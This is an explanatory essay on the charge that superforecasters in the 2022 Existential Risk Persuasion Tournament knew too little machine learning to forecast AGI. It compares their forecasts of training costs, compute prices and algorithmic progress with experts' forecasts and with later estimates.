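# The charge that superforecasters know too little machine learning to forecast AGI

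## Superforecasters, AI experts and their dates for AGI

Superforecasters are people who ranked in the top few per cent for accuracy in tournaments where thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of future events. Most of those events were political or economic and at most a year or two away. In 2022 a group of superforecasters joined a study that included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. They expected AGI later than the study's AI experts did. Critics answered that superforecasters knew too little about machine learning, which means building software by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Whether that charge is fair depends partly on who was in each group and exactly what they forecast.

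### How superforecasters earned the name

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting competition between research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with volunteers recruited online. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the volunteers were forty years old on average, 83% were men, 74% were US citizens, and more than half had postgraduate training. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams of their own for the following year.

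Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that the typical questions were about who would win an election in some foreign country, what the price of gold would be, or whether there would be protests in a certain place (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). These questions have clear answers that come soon, so the organisers could score each person many times.

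The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a candidate's victory. If the candidate wins, the score on that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if the candidate loses it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some versions also add the squared error for the event's not happening, which doubles all these numbers.)

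Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". If candidates of this kind win 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, while one who says 100% and one who says 60% will both average a worse 0.20. But that difference is small compared with the luck in any single outcome, so it takes a great many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

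Luck could also explain why forecasters placed in the top 2% after one year, in which case many of them should have slipped back towards the average in the next. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) looked for this decline in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* and did not find it. Superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Being placed in elite teams may have helped them, since members of these teams shared news and asked their teammates questions more than other participants did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

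Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. A question about a technology nobody has built, with a deadline decades away and perhaps a 1% chance of early arrival, falls well outside that range.

### Who counts as an AI expert

"Expert" has no such test behind it. Studies of AI forecasts have drawn on at least three sorts of people, who know different things.

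*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast, made in late 2023, gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. When the 2023 survey asked the similar question of when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. The wording also affected the "every task" forecast. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while the answers of those who named a probability for a given year implied 34 years. This spread supports Grace and colleagues' remark that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

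People who work on AI safety or AI policy are another kind of expert. They have usually spent more time than most academics thinking about what very capable systems would do, and may have spent less time building any. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. People who are already worried may be more likely to go into safety or policy work, so the correlation does not show whether knowing the ideas causes worry or worry leads people to learn them.

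Lab insiders work at the companies that build the most capable models. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, observes that a few major labs outside ordinary academia now lead AI progress. Insiders can see results before anyone else, but their careers, and often their money, depend on the outcome. Most of the "AI experts" in published surveys are not insiders, so findings about one group can't be assumed to hold for the other.

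### The 2022 tournament

The study behind the charge is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It covered catastrophic risks in general, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts, but the institute's texts differ on how many there were of each. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while others give the reverse. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AGI forecasts, because only a fraction of either group answered the AGI questions.

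The organisers looked for experts by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, and it leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to report figures quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. There was selection among the superforecasters too, three of whom told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

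The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage, participants wrote down their reasons as well as their probabilities, and these rationales came to more than five million words.

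Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit long-run questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions due in 2024 and 2030, the organisers set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule. A bonus for being right about 2100 would mean little to participants, so on the long-run questions about existential risk the organisers paid them for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. There is some evidence that this works. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. The XPT also gave cash prizes for persuasion, with teammates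 voting on whose comments and explanations were most useful.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were about as good as two ten-year-olds arguing. Attrition made things worse, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

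### The gap over AGI

One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on machine superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

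The AI experts' figure for 2030 is nine times the superforecasters'. Their figure for 2050 is a little over twice as high, and by 2100 the two groups' figures are close. So both groups thought AGI was likely this century and differed mainly over how soon.

Only five AI experts answered this question, so their median is one person's answer. The five were not a random sample of AI experts, and even if they had been, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would have had only a 94% chance of containing the profession's true median. During the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled, while that of the superforecasters' answers shrank by two fifths.

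A second question, which drew a few more answers, asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields of expertise, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The median answer was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts. Academic researchers had also said 2060 in their survey that year, but for machines that outdo people at every task, which is a much more demanding standard.

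After the tournament, the institute sent out a questionnaire, with no payment for accuracy and no discussion, and 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts replied. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% and the experts' was 20%, with AGI defined as AI cheap enough to replace human labour entirely or a change just as profound. Both figures are lower than the same groups' figures for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, so the wording of the question affected the forecasts at least as much as the forecasters' profession did. The questionnaire also asked about transformative AI, defined as AI that brings about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. In the tournament, five AI experts had put 25% on such a year before 2100. The 23 who answered the questionnaire put 5% on it, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Yet those same 23 gave 15% to transformative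 AI by 2070, and an event cannot be likelier by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

The size of the gap in 2022 is therefore uncertain, and the "9% against 1%" comparison depends on five people. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the superforecasters gave the lower probability or the later date on all of these questions.

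The outcome in 2030 will not easily show which group was right, either. If AGI has not arrived by then, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 9% gets 0.0081, a difference too small to matter when averaged with a handful of other questions. The scores would differ clearly only if AGI had arrived, and both would be poor, at 0.98 and 0.83. On the short-run questions that have already resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, though the experts were closer on AI. AGI dates collected in 2026 no longer show the same gap between the groups.

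### Compute, algorithms, benchmarks and time horizons

In their rationales, the teams weighed impressive recent progress against the possibility that it would run into an obstacle, such as a shortage of training data. Much of that argument, and of the later criticism, uses four machine learning terms.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and people often express it as the cost of those operations. Developers care about it because models have tended to improve in a fairly regular way as compute and data increase, a pattern known as scaling laws.

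Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers train an equally capable model with less compute. If a better method halves the operations needed to train a given model, a developer with the same compute budget can train as if that budget had doubled.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The XPT included a question about MATH, a benchmark made up of problems from school mathematics competitions.

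A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

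## What the charge says and what technical familiarity means

The charge against the superforecasters rests on four premises, each of which leans on the one before:

1. The superforecasters in the XPT and similar exercises know little machine learning.
2. Because of this, they underrate how fast compute, algorithms and AI capabilities grow.
3. Because they underrate that growth, they forecast AI less accurately than people who know the field.
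4. Their later dates for AGI therefore deserve less weight.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A forecaster who knows no machine learning can still copy a growth rate from a chart. Another may know a lot and still expect slow progress because earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI ended in disappointment. If superforecasters forecast AI badly for a reason like that, their AGI dates still deserve less weight, but teaching them machine learning would do little to improve the dates. The last link requires the most extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts were closer than superforecasters on the AI questions that have resolved, but those questions ran for about three years at most, and the disputed AGI dates are decades away.

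### Who has made the charge

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that the superforecasters of 2022 "lack expertise in AI" and made predictions about the growth of training compute that have already proved wrong. It also has reservations unrelated to machine learning, because the forecasts date from just before ChatGPT came out and skill at short-range political questions may not carry over to distant, novel events.

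Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, made a more detailed case in an account published in July 2023. He wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He thought they were reasoning sensibly from too little information. Somebody who followed AI through headlines and reports for lay readers would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always about thirty years off. But McCluskey thought the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which industries seldom do.

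Other critics, in online discussions of the tournament, have offered two reasons why subject knowledge should matter more for AI than for the questions on which superforecasters built their reputations. The first is that most people follow politics all their lives, so even non-specialists have a workable picture of how governments behave, but few people had such a picture of AI in 2022. The second is that forecasters can use past elections and wars to estimate base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count.

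One of these critics goes further and argues that a useful AGI forecast needs a "gears-level" model of how AGI would work, meaning an account of the system's parts and how they would interact. The critic reasons that people define AGI by what it can do, but developers get there by changing how systems work internally, and a small internal change can produce a large jump in ability or none. The critic concludes that forecasters without such a model are extrapolating the wrong thing, and would rather have a single prediction from an expert who has one than the predictions of every skilled forecaster who doesn't.

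Asking forecasters to have a detailed model of how AGI will work is much more demanding than asking them to know some machine learning, and perhaps nobody meets that standard. If researchers do not yet know how AGI will work, any such model is a guess, and experts can hold models that contradict one another. A forecaster would then need a way to choose between them, and superforecasters are supposed to be good at that kind of judgement.

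Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it makes sense to defer to experts at the frontier of AI if the field is changing so fast that only they understand what is going on. He gave scaling laws as an example. Otherwise, the superforecasters' record counts for more. He declined to say which group to trust.

### Four kinds of familiarity

"Technical familiarity" can mean at least four things in this argument, and people acquire them in different ways.

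The easiest technical knowledge to acquire is how fast training compute has grown, how fast its price has fallen, and how benchmark scores have moved. A forecaster can know these trends without any other technical knowledge. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to the XPT with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a sceptic who wrote that a question about the future price of computing power was "very far away from my area of understanding" and that the forecast came mostly from "crude estimates of current trends". A forecaster can learn the trends in an afternoon, since a few good charts contain most of the information. But the charts don't show how long a trend will last, or what a model trained with a hundred times more compute will be able to do.

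Understanding the methods means knowing what happens in a training run, why bigger runs have tended to give better models, and which problems remain unsolved. Someone who has taken a good university course can explain how a neural network learns from its errors without knowing what the largest training run cost. McCluskey's main success at persuasion depended on knowledge of the methods. A superforecaster thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, so McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causal reasoning. The superforecaster then began to imagine that the problem might be solvable. A chart of compute would not have addressed this worry, which had some basis. Pearl's methods can work out the effect of an action once somebody has supplied a diagram of what influences what, but learning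 the diagram from raw data was still an open research problem when McCluskey wrote.

Research experience is another kind of familiarity, and it takes years to gain. People who have designed and run their own experiments know how often a promising idea fails. But they may not know where the field as a whole is heading, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a published AI researcher may specialize in one type of algorithm. Published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later the survey estimate was 2025, and 80,000 Hours judges that models could do it by 2024 at the latest and perhaps already in 2023. Because these researchers were wrong, it is hard to treat a failed forecast about AI as proof that the forecaster knew no machine learning, as critics sometimes do with the superforecasters' failed forecasts about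 compute.

The last kind is unpublished information from inside the labs, such as how the next model scores, which methods have stopped working, and how much the company plans to spend. A lawyer at a lab might see an unreleased model without knowing how to train one, even though a professor with thirty years of publications has to wait for the release. One critic of the tournament argued that the people best at predicting AI progress mostly work at the leading labs, because how compute turns into ability at particular tasks is a trade secret. Still, an insider's lead over the public usually lasts only until the next release, so it should help more with a question about next year than with one about 2050.

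The same critic thought an outsider could have beaten the tournament's forecasts by extrapolating spending, hardware prices and scaling laws, then guessing what tasks the resulting models could perform. If so, much of the knowledge the superforecasters lacked could be learned in an afternoon, although their written rationales on compute are better evidence of what they knew than his opinion. He made the same criticism of the experts, most of whom he thought knew little about AI.

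### Who knew what in the tournament

McCluskey agreed that the problem was not confined to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues quote his remark that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". It seemed to him that the organisers had picked experts for having a respectable publication on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological risks. He expected such people to do better than random guessing, "but maybe not by a large margin". Since neither group seemed to know much about AI that he didn't already know, he suspected that many of the changes of mind during the tournament came from poorly informed people persuading one another.

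The organisers, however, wrote that their experts included well-published AI researchers from top academic and industrial labs, as well as graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. In their full report on the tournament, they classed 32 of the 80 experts as AI experts. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, and 33 worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks.

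Both descriptions can be accurate. Participants mostly saw the discussion in their own teams, and by Hadshar's count fewer than a third of the 32 AI experts answered even the more widely answered of the AGI questions. A researcher with real expertise could therefore have been on the list without taking part in any argument about AGI that McCluskey read.

The low turnout also affects what the "expert" forecast means. More than half of the experts who gave a probability for the Bostrom question came from fields other than AI. One biology expert later recalled having little to contribute on the AI questions and going along with everyone else's predictions. A median that includes answers like that can't show much about whether knowing machine learning improves forecasts.

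The background figures in the tournament report don't show whether the experts or the superforecasters knew more machine learning. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, but such work can be on nuclear policy or the ethics of extinction and may not involve any machine learning. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the recruitment of experts was "somewhat ad hoc" and that the experts were perhaps younger than people would imagine. He would have preferred to sample from a list of, say, 2,000 people chosen by a stated rule.

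Another participant, who was less worried about AI, endorsed McCluskey's criticism. This forecaster found that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the objections of technically minded critics such as Quintin Pope. McCluskey thought AI was underrated in 2022 and this participant thought its dangers were being overrated, so each had a reason to find the opposing camp ill-informed. The point they agree on, that few people in the discussions showed much knowledge of machine learning, is more credible.

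Participants may have known more than they wrote in the comment threads. Damien Laird, who also took part, doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics, and kept wanting to set up calls to dig into people's assumptions. McCluskey admitted something similar about himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect powerful AI soon, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think the recent advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

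The follow-up study offers better evidence about the superforecasters because some of them described their own limits. Its sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, whom the organisers chose partly for the quality of their XPT rationales. On the price of computing power, one sceptic reported "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" and invited corrections. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that sceptics who weren't subject specialists were especially candid on technical questions. If forecasters chosen partly for their good reasoning felt out of their depth, the others probably knew no more.

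The study also tested whether misunderstanding explained the disagreement. The sceptics read a series of essays on the importance of the coming century and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with specialists, including one from the AI lab DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried group. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as the other side put them. Yet the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the disagreement was not simply a result of misunderstanding.

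A forecaster can correctly report the argument that AI progress is on a steep path without being able to judge whether the path will continue, so a correct report is limited evidence that the forecaster understands machine learning. Some participants complained that the other group had its facts wrong, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. The forecasts were also about catastrophe, so a sceptic could have come to expect AGI twenty years sooner and still thought extinction very unlikely.

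The first premise is false as a claim about every superforecaster. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* profiles a man who qualified as a superforecaster in the third season of the Good Judgment Project, works on managing the risks of AI, and helps lead the International AI Safety Report, which draws on 100 AI experts. His profile lists a business degree and a financial analyst's charter, so his case also shows that a person can come to know AI well without a research career.

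Most of the superforecasters in these studies probably had little grasp of machine learning methods and no research experience, and in that sense the premise is true. It is much less clear whether they were also ignorant of the trend data. The AI experts surely had an advantage on average, but it may have been smaller in the tournament's discussions than the word "expert" suggests.

### The counter-charge

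Sceptics have a complaint of their own, and it runs parallel to the first:

1. People close to AI research have little skill at forecasting, and they mix mainly with others who share their expectations or stand to gain from them.
2. Because of this, they overrate how quickly more compute and better algorithms will lead to AGI.
3. Because they overrate that speed, they forecast AI less accurately than experienced generalists.
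4. Their earlier dates for AGI therefore deserve less weight.

One sceptic in the follow-up study complained that the worried group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and likened its scenarios to the fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The complaint against lab insiders has more to do with money and careers. 80,000 Hours notes that the leaders of AI companies are selected for optimism about AI, want to promote their work and raise funds, and have been too optimistic in the past. It also says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

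A more general version of the complaint is that knowing a subject is different from being able to predict it. Airline pilots know a great deal about flying and land planes safely every day, but most professional stock pickers fail to beat the market despite their knowledge of companies. AI researchers might resemble either group. The timing of AGI may also depend on regulation, investment and supplies of chips and electricity, where a machine learning researcher may have no more expertise than a superforecaster.

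Both charges could be correct, since one group could know too little about AI while the other is too excited about it. But the right date doesn't have to lie between the two groups' answers, because both might be wrong in the same direction. Karger made this point to Rodriguez and Harris about the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe.

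## What superforecasters expected of compute and algorithms

The second premise of the charge is that superforecasters underrate the growth of compute and algorithms because they know little machine learning. Three XPT questions are directly relevant. Participants forecast how much a developer would spend on compute for the largest single AI experiment, how cheap computing would become, and how much less compute it would take to train an image classifier to a fixed standard.

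The three quantities matter because they multiply. Suppose a developer spends S dollars on a training run, each dollar buys P operations, and better methods let each operation do what A operations would have done in some earlier year. The run's "effective compute" is S × P × A. If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same three inputs in a much-discussed 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her forecasts show what a specialist expected. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the superforecasters' medians into the same units as Cotra's. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. The last column of the table gives estimates published since, mostly by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models and chips.

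| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Estimates since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $490 million in 2025 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 7 to 9 months |
| Price of computing halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 8 to 9 months |

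These growth rates cover different periods. The superforecasters' rates for spending and prices run from 2024 to 2050, and their rate for compute needs runs from 2024 to 2030. Cotra's rates start in 2025, and the later estimates cover only recent years. The superforecasters could therefore still be right about how fast prices fall on average through 2050 if progress slows, but a slowdown would no longer be enough to make their spending forecast right.

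### Spending on the largest training run

If spending doubles every 8.4 years, the superforecasters' $35 million at the end of 2024 grows about 8.5-fold by the end of 2050, to only about $300 million. Participants also gave a high-end figure that they thought spending had a 5% chance of exceeding. The median high-end figure was $70 million for 2024 and doubled every 6.7 years, reaching only about $1 billion by 2050.

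*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The cost of the largest training run passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 about twenty-five years early.

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because xAI's public statements about the model's training were vague. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million chip-hours at roughly $2 each, for a total of about $490 million. A second calculation, based on the value the chips lost during training and the electricity they used, gave the same total, but it relied on the same estimate of chip-hours. The true cost would have to be almost 40% below the estimate to be as low as $300 million.

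Estimates of the growth rate differ too, but none is close to a doubling every 8.4 years. Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their day and found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or doubled every nine months. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give a slightly faster rate, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive run with a published estimate rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, when growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised it about eighteenfold. But the underlying database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive ones.

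Estimates of spending also depend on what is counted. Developers keep their chips after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for electricity and the value the chips lose while it lasts. By this method, GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, while buying the chips for it cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives figures that are on average about twice as high as theirs. The $40 million figure is therefore the most favorable to the superforecasters.

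Hadshar points out in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the $35 million forecast may already have been too low when the tournament closed. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million in August 2022, two months before participants stopped forecasting. But OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, so the forecasters lacked inside information that an academic machine learning researcher would have lacked too. The secrecy of that training run can't explain why they expected so little growth afterwards, because there were public signs that developers would soon spend more, such as Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019.

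### Why the teams expected spending to level off

The published quotations from the team rationales identify teams only by number, and some teams included experts, so the arguments can't all be attributed to superforecasters.

One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", noting that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system of 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model of 2022, had cost similar amounts. This shows ignorance of the trend. AlphaZero was an exceptionally large run for 2017, and costs vary so widely around the trend that comparing two badly chosen models can hide years of growth. The team had some excuse, since Cottier and colleagues say that few concrete public estimates of training costs existed until recently. But Hadshar mentions a well-known OpenAI post from 2018, in which the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every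 3.6 months, and a later analysis that put the figure at about six months. Either would have given the team reason to doubt that costs were flat.

Another team did know about the 2018 trend and argued that it couldn't last. It calculated that spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could afford. The argument was reasonable, and growth that fast did end. But slower exponential growth could continue for a long time. If the largest run cost $10 million in 2022 and costs doubled every nine months, it would take five years to reach $1 billion. Cotra had noted that Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. The team had ruled out one growth rate and then forecast almost no growth, a gap in its reasoning that it could have noticed without knowing any machine learning.

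The tournament's participants might have done better by trusting trends more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that on the resolved XPT questions, which covered several subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored extrapolation.

Some participants thought easy money was over, since Meta and Google were cutting costs. This was another reasonable argument that turned out to be wrong, and Cotra made it too. In an August 2022 update, she wrote that the downturn in technology companies made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

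The argument about data limits required more technical knowledge. In 2022, DeepMind researchers had used a model named Chinchilla to show that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team cited this work and reasoned that models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would not have enough text, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. Someone on that team had evidently read recent research, but the Chinchilla result concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, and DeepMind's result implied that a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both. The shortage of text was a legitimate concern, but it did not stop spending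 from growing. A participant on another team had doubted that the shortage would last, because the supply of other kinds of data, such as video, could still grow.

Several teams thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset any growth in model size, so spending would level off or even fall after 2030. This would make sense if developers wanted to reach a fixed level of ability as cheaply as possible. But they wanted better models, and had reason to expect from scaling laws that more compute would produce them. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, while spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Together these account for the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so developers used the savings to train larger models and also spent much more. Of all the rationales, this one best fits the charge that the forecasters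 didn't understand machine learning methods.

A related suggestion was that the recent spending had been "researchers showing off" and that companies would soon cut back. Language models earned little money in 2022, so doubts about the return on larger ones were fair, but the suggestion left out the technical reason for building larger models.

One team wondered whether spending on a single training run had a limit, since developers seemed to agree that a run shouldn't last more than a few months. This was sensible but incomplete, because longer runs account for only about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, so most of it came from more and better chips. The team also mentioned possible limits on how many chips could work in parallel, but those limits turned out to be much higher than its forecast implied. Another idea, that developers might eventually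 build AI from many separately trained modules and so keep each experiment small, could still prove right by 2050.

The clearest sign that forecasters misread the question is one of their arguments about secrecy. The tournament report lists, among the reasons for lower forecasts, that the most expensive experiments might never become public. Secrecy would lower the answer only if secret runs didn't count, but the resolution criteria included them. Cotra had drawn the opposite conclusion, guessing that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times bigger than the largest public one. Hadshar could not tell whether the forecasters disagreed with Cotra, overlooked this possibility or misunderstood the criteria. Multiplying $35 million by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, so such a misreading could account for a large part of the error about 2024, but it has no bearing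 on the growth rate.

Most of the low forecasts came from a simple method. One team explained that it reached its lower estimates, including its median, by applying "a modest multiplier" to the cost of present projects. For its higher estimates, it followed Cotra and asked how much companies could afford and how much they stood to gain. So at least some participants had considered the case for rapid growth and rejected it. People often start from today's figure and adjust too little when a quantity compounds, even in fields they know well. The arguments for higher spending included fierce competition between rich companies and the likelihood that investment would increase as AI created value. The team that made the second argument still had a median of $25 million for 2024.

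### The experts' forecasts and Cotra's billion dollars

If ignorance of machine learning caused the low forecasts, the experts should have done much better. They did somewhat better on the level of spending, with a final median of $60 million for 2024. Hadshar gives a 90% range for annual growth in spending of 5.7% to 19.5% for the experts and 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters. At the top of the experts' range, spending would still take almost four years to double.

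Only 14 to 19 experts answered these questions, and five to seven of them specialised in AI, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers believed. Epoch AI's forecasters, who knew the trend data, assumed in a 2023 model that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. By comparison, growth of 2.4-fold a year is an increase of 140%. Their range was much closer to what followed than either XPT group's, but it was also too low for the next few years.

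The experts began the tournament with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The discussion seems to have moved the experts further from the truth, though some of the fall could have come from experts with high forecasts dropping out, since half of the experts left before the end. If persuasion was responsible, the experts can't have been very sure of what they knew, because an argument that costs had been stable at $10 million should not have persuaded someone who had seen the data.

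If Grok 4 was the most expensive training run of 2025, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by that year was too high by about a factor of two. The superforecasters' path would have reached about $38 million, too low by a factor of thirteen.

But Cotra's forecast looked worse in October 2022 than it does now. In 2020 she had thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. One XPT team noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had cost only $4.6 million. GPT-4, which cost $40 million, did not come out until 2023. A superforecaster who compared Cotra's predictions for 2020 and 2021 with the public record would have had good reason to discount her predictions for later years.

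Some developer may have spent $1 billion on a run without publishing the details. Cottier and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to that much on a single run that year. Yet as of mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies can afford larger ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, although this includes running models for customers as well as training them.

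The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and the tournament report counted forecasts below $110 million for that year among the lower ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models that year will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which cover much more than the cost of one run. If the ratio of investment to run cost stays at GPT-4's twenty to one, a $200 billion investment would correspond to a run costing about $10 billion.

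### The price of computing

Participants forecast the lowest retail price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 into 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimated that the figure had reached 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023, six times the superforecasters' median and outside their 90% range.

One team's rationale explains much of the error. Five of the team's eight forecasters had used faulty data, many of them because the question's description had pointed them to an outdated Wikipedia article. They predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. The organisers share the blame for the bad source, but somebody who followed the hardware market would have noticed that the figures were old. At least one member did notice, but the team wrote that its forecasts for all dates were probably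 faulty instead of correcting them. This showed both ignorance of basic facts about the field and a lack of effort. Another team complained that few people had worked on the question and that their inputs were wrong.

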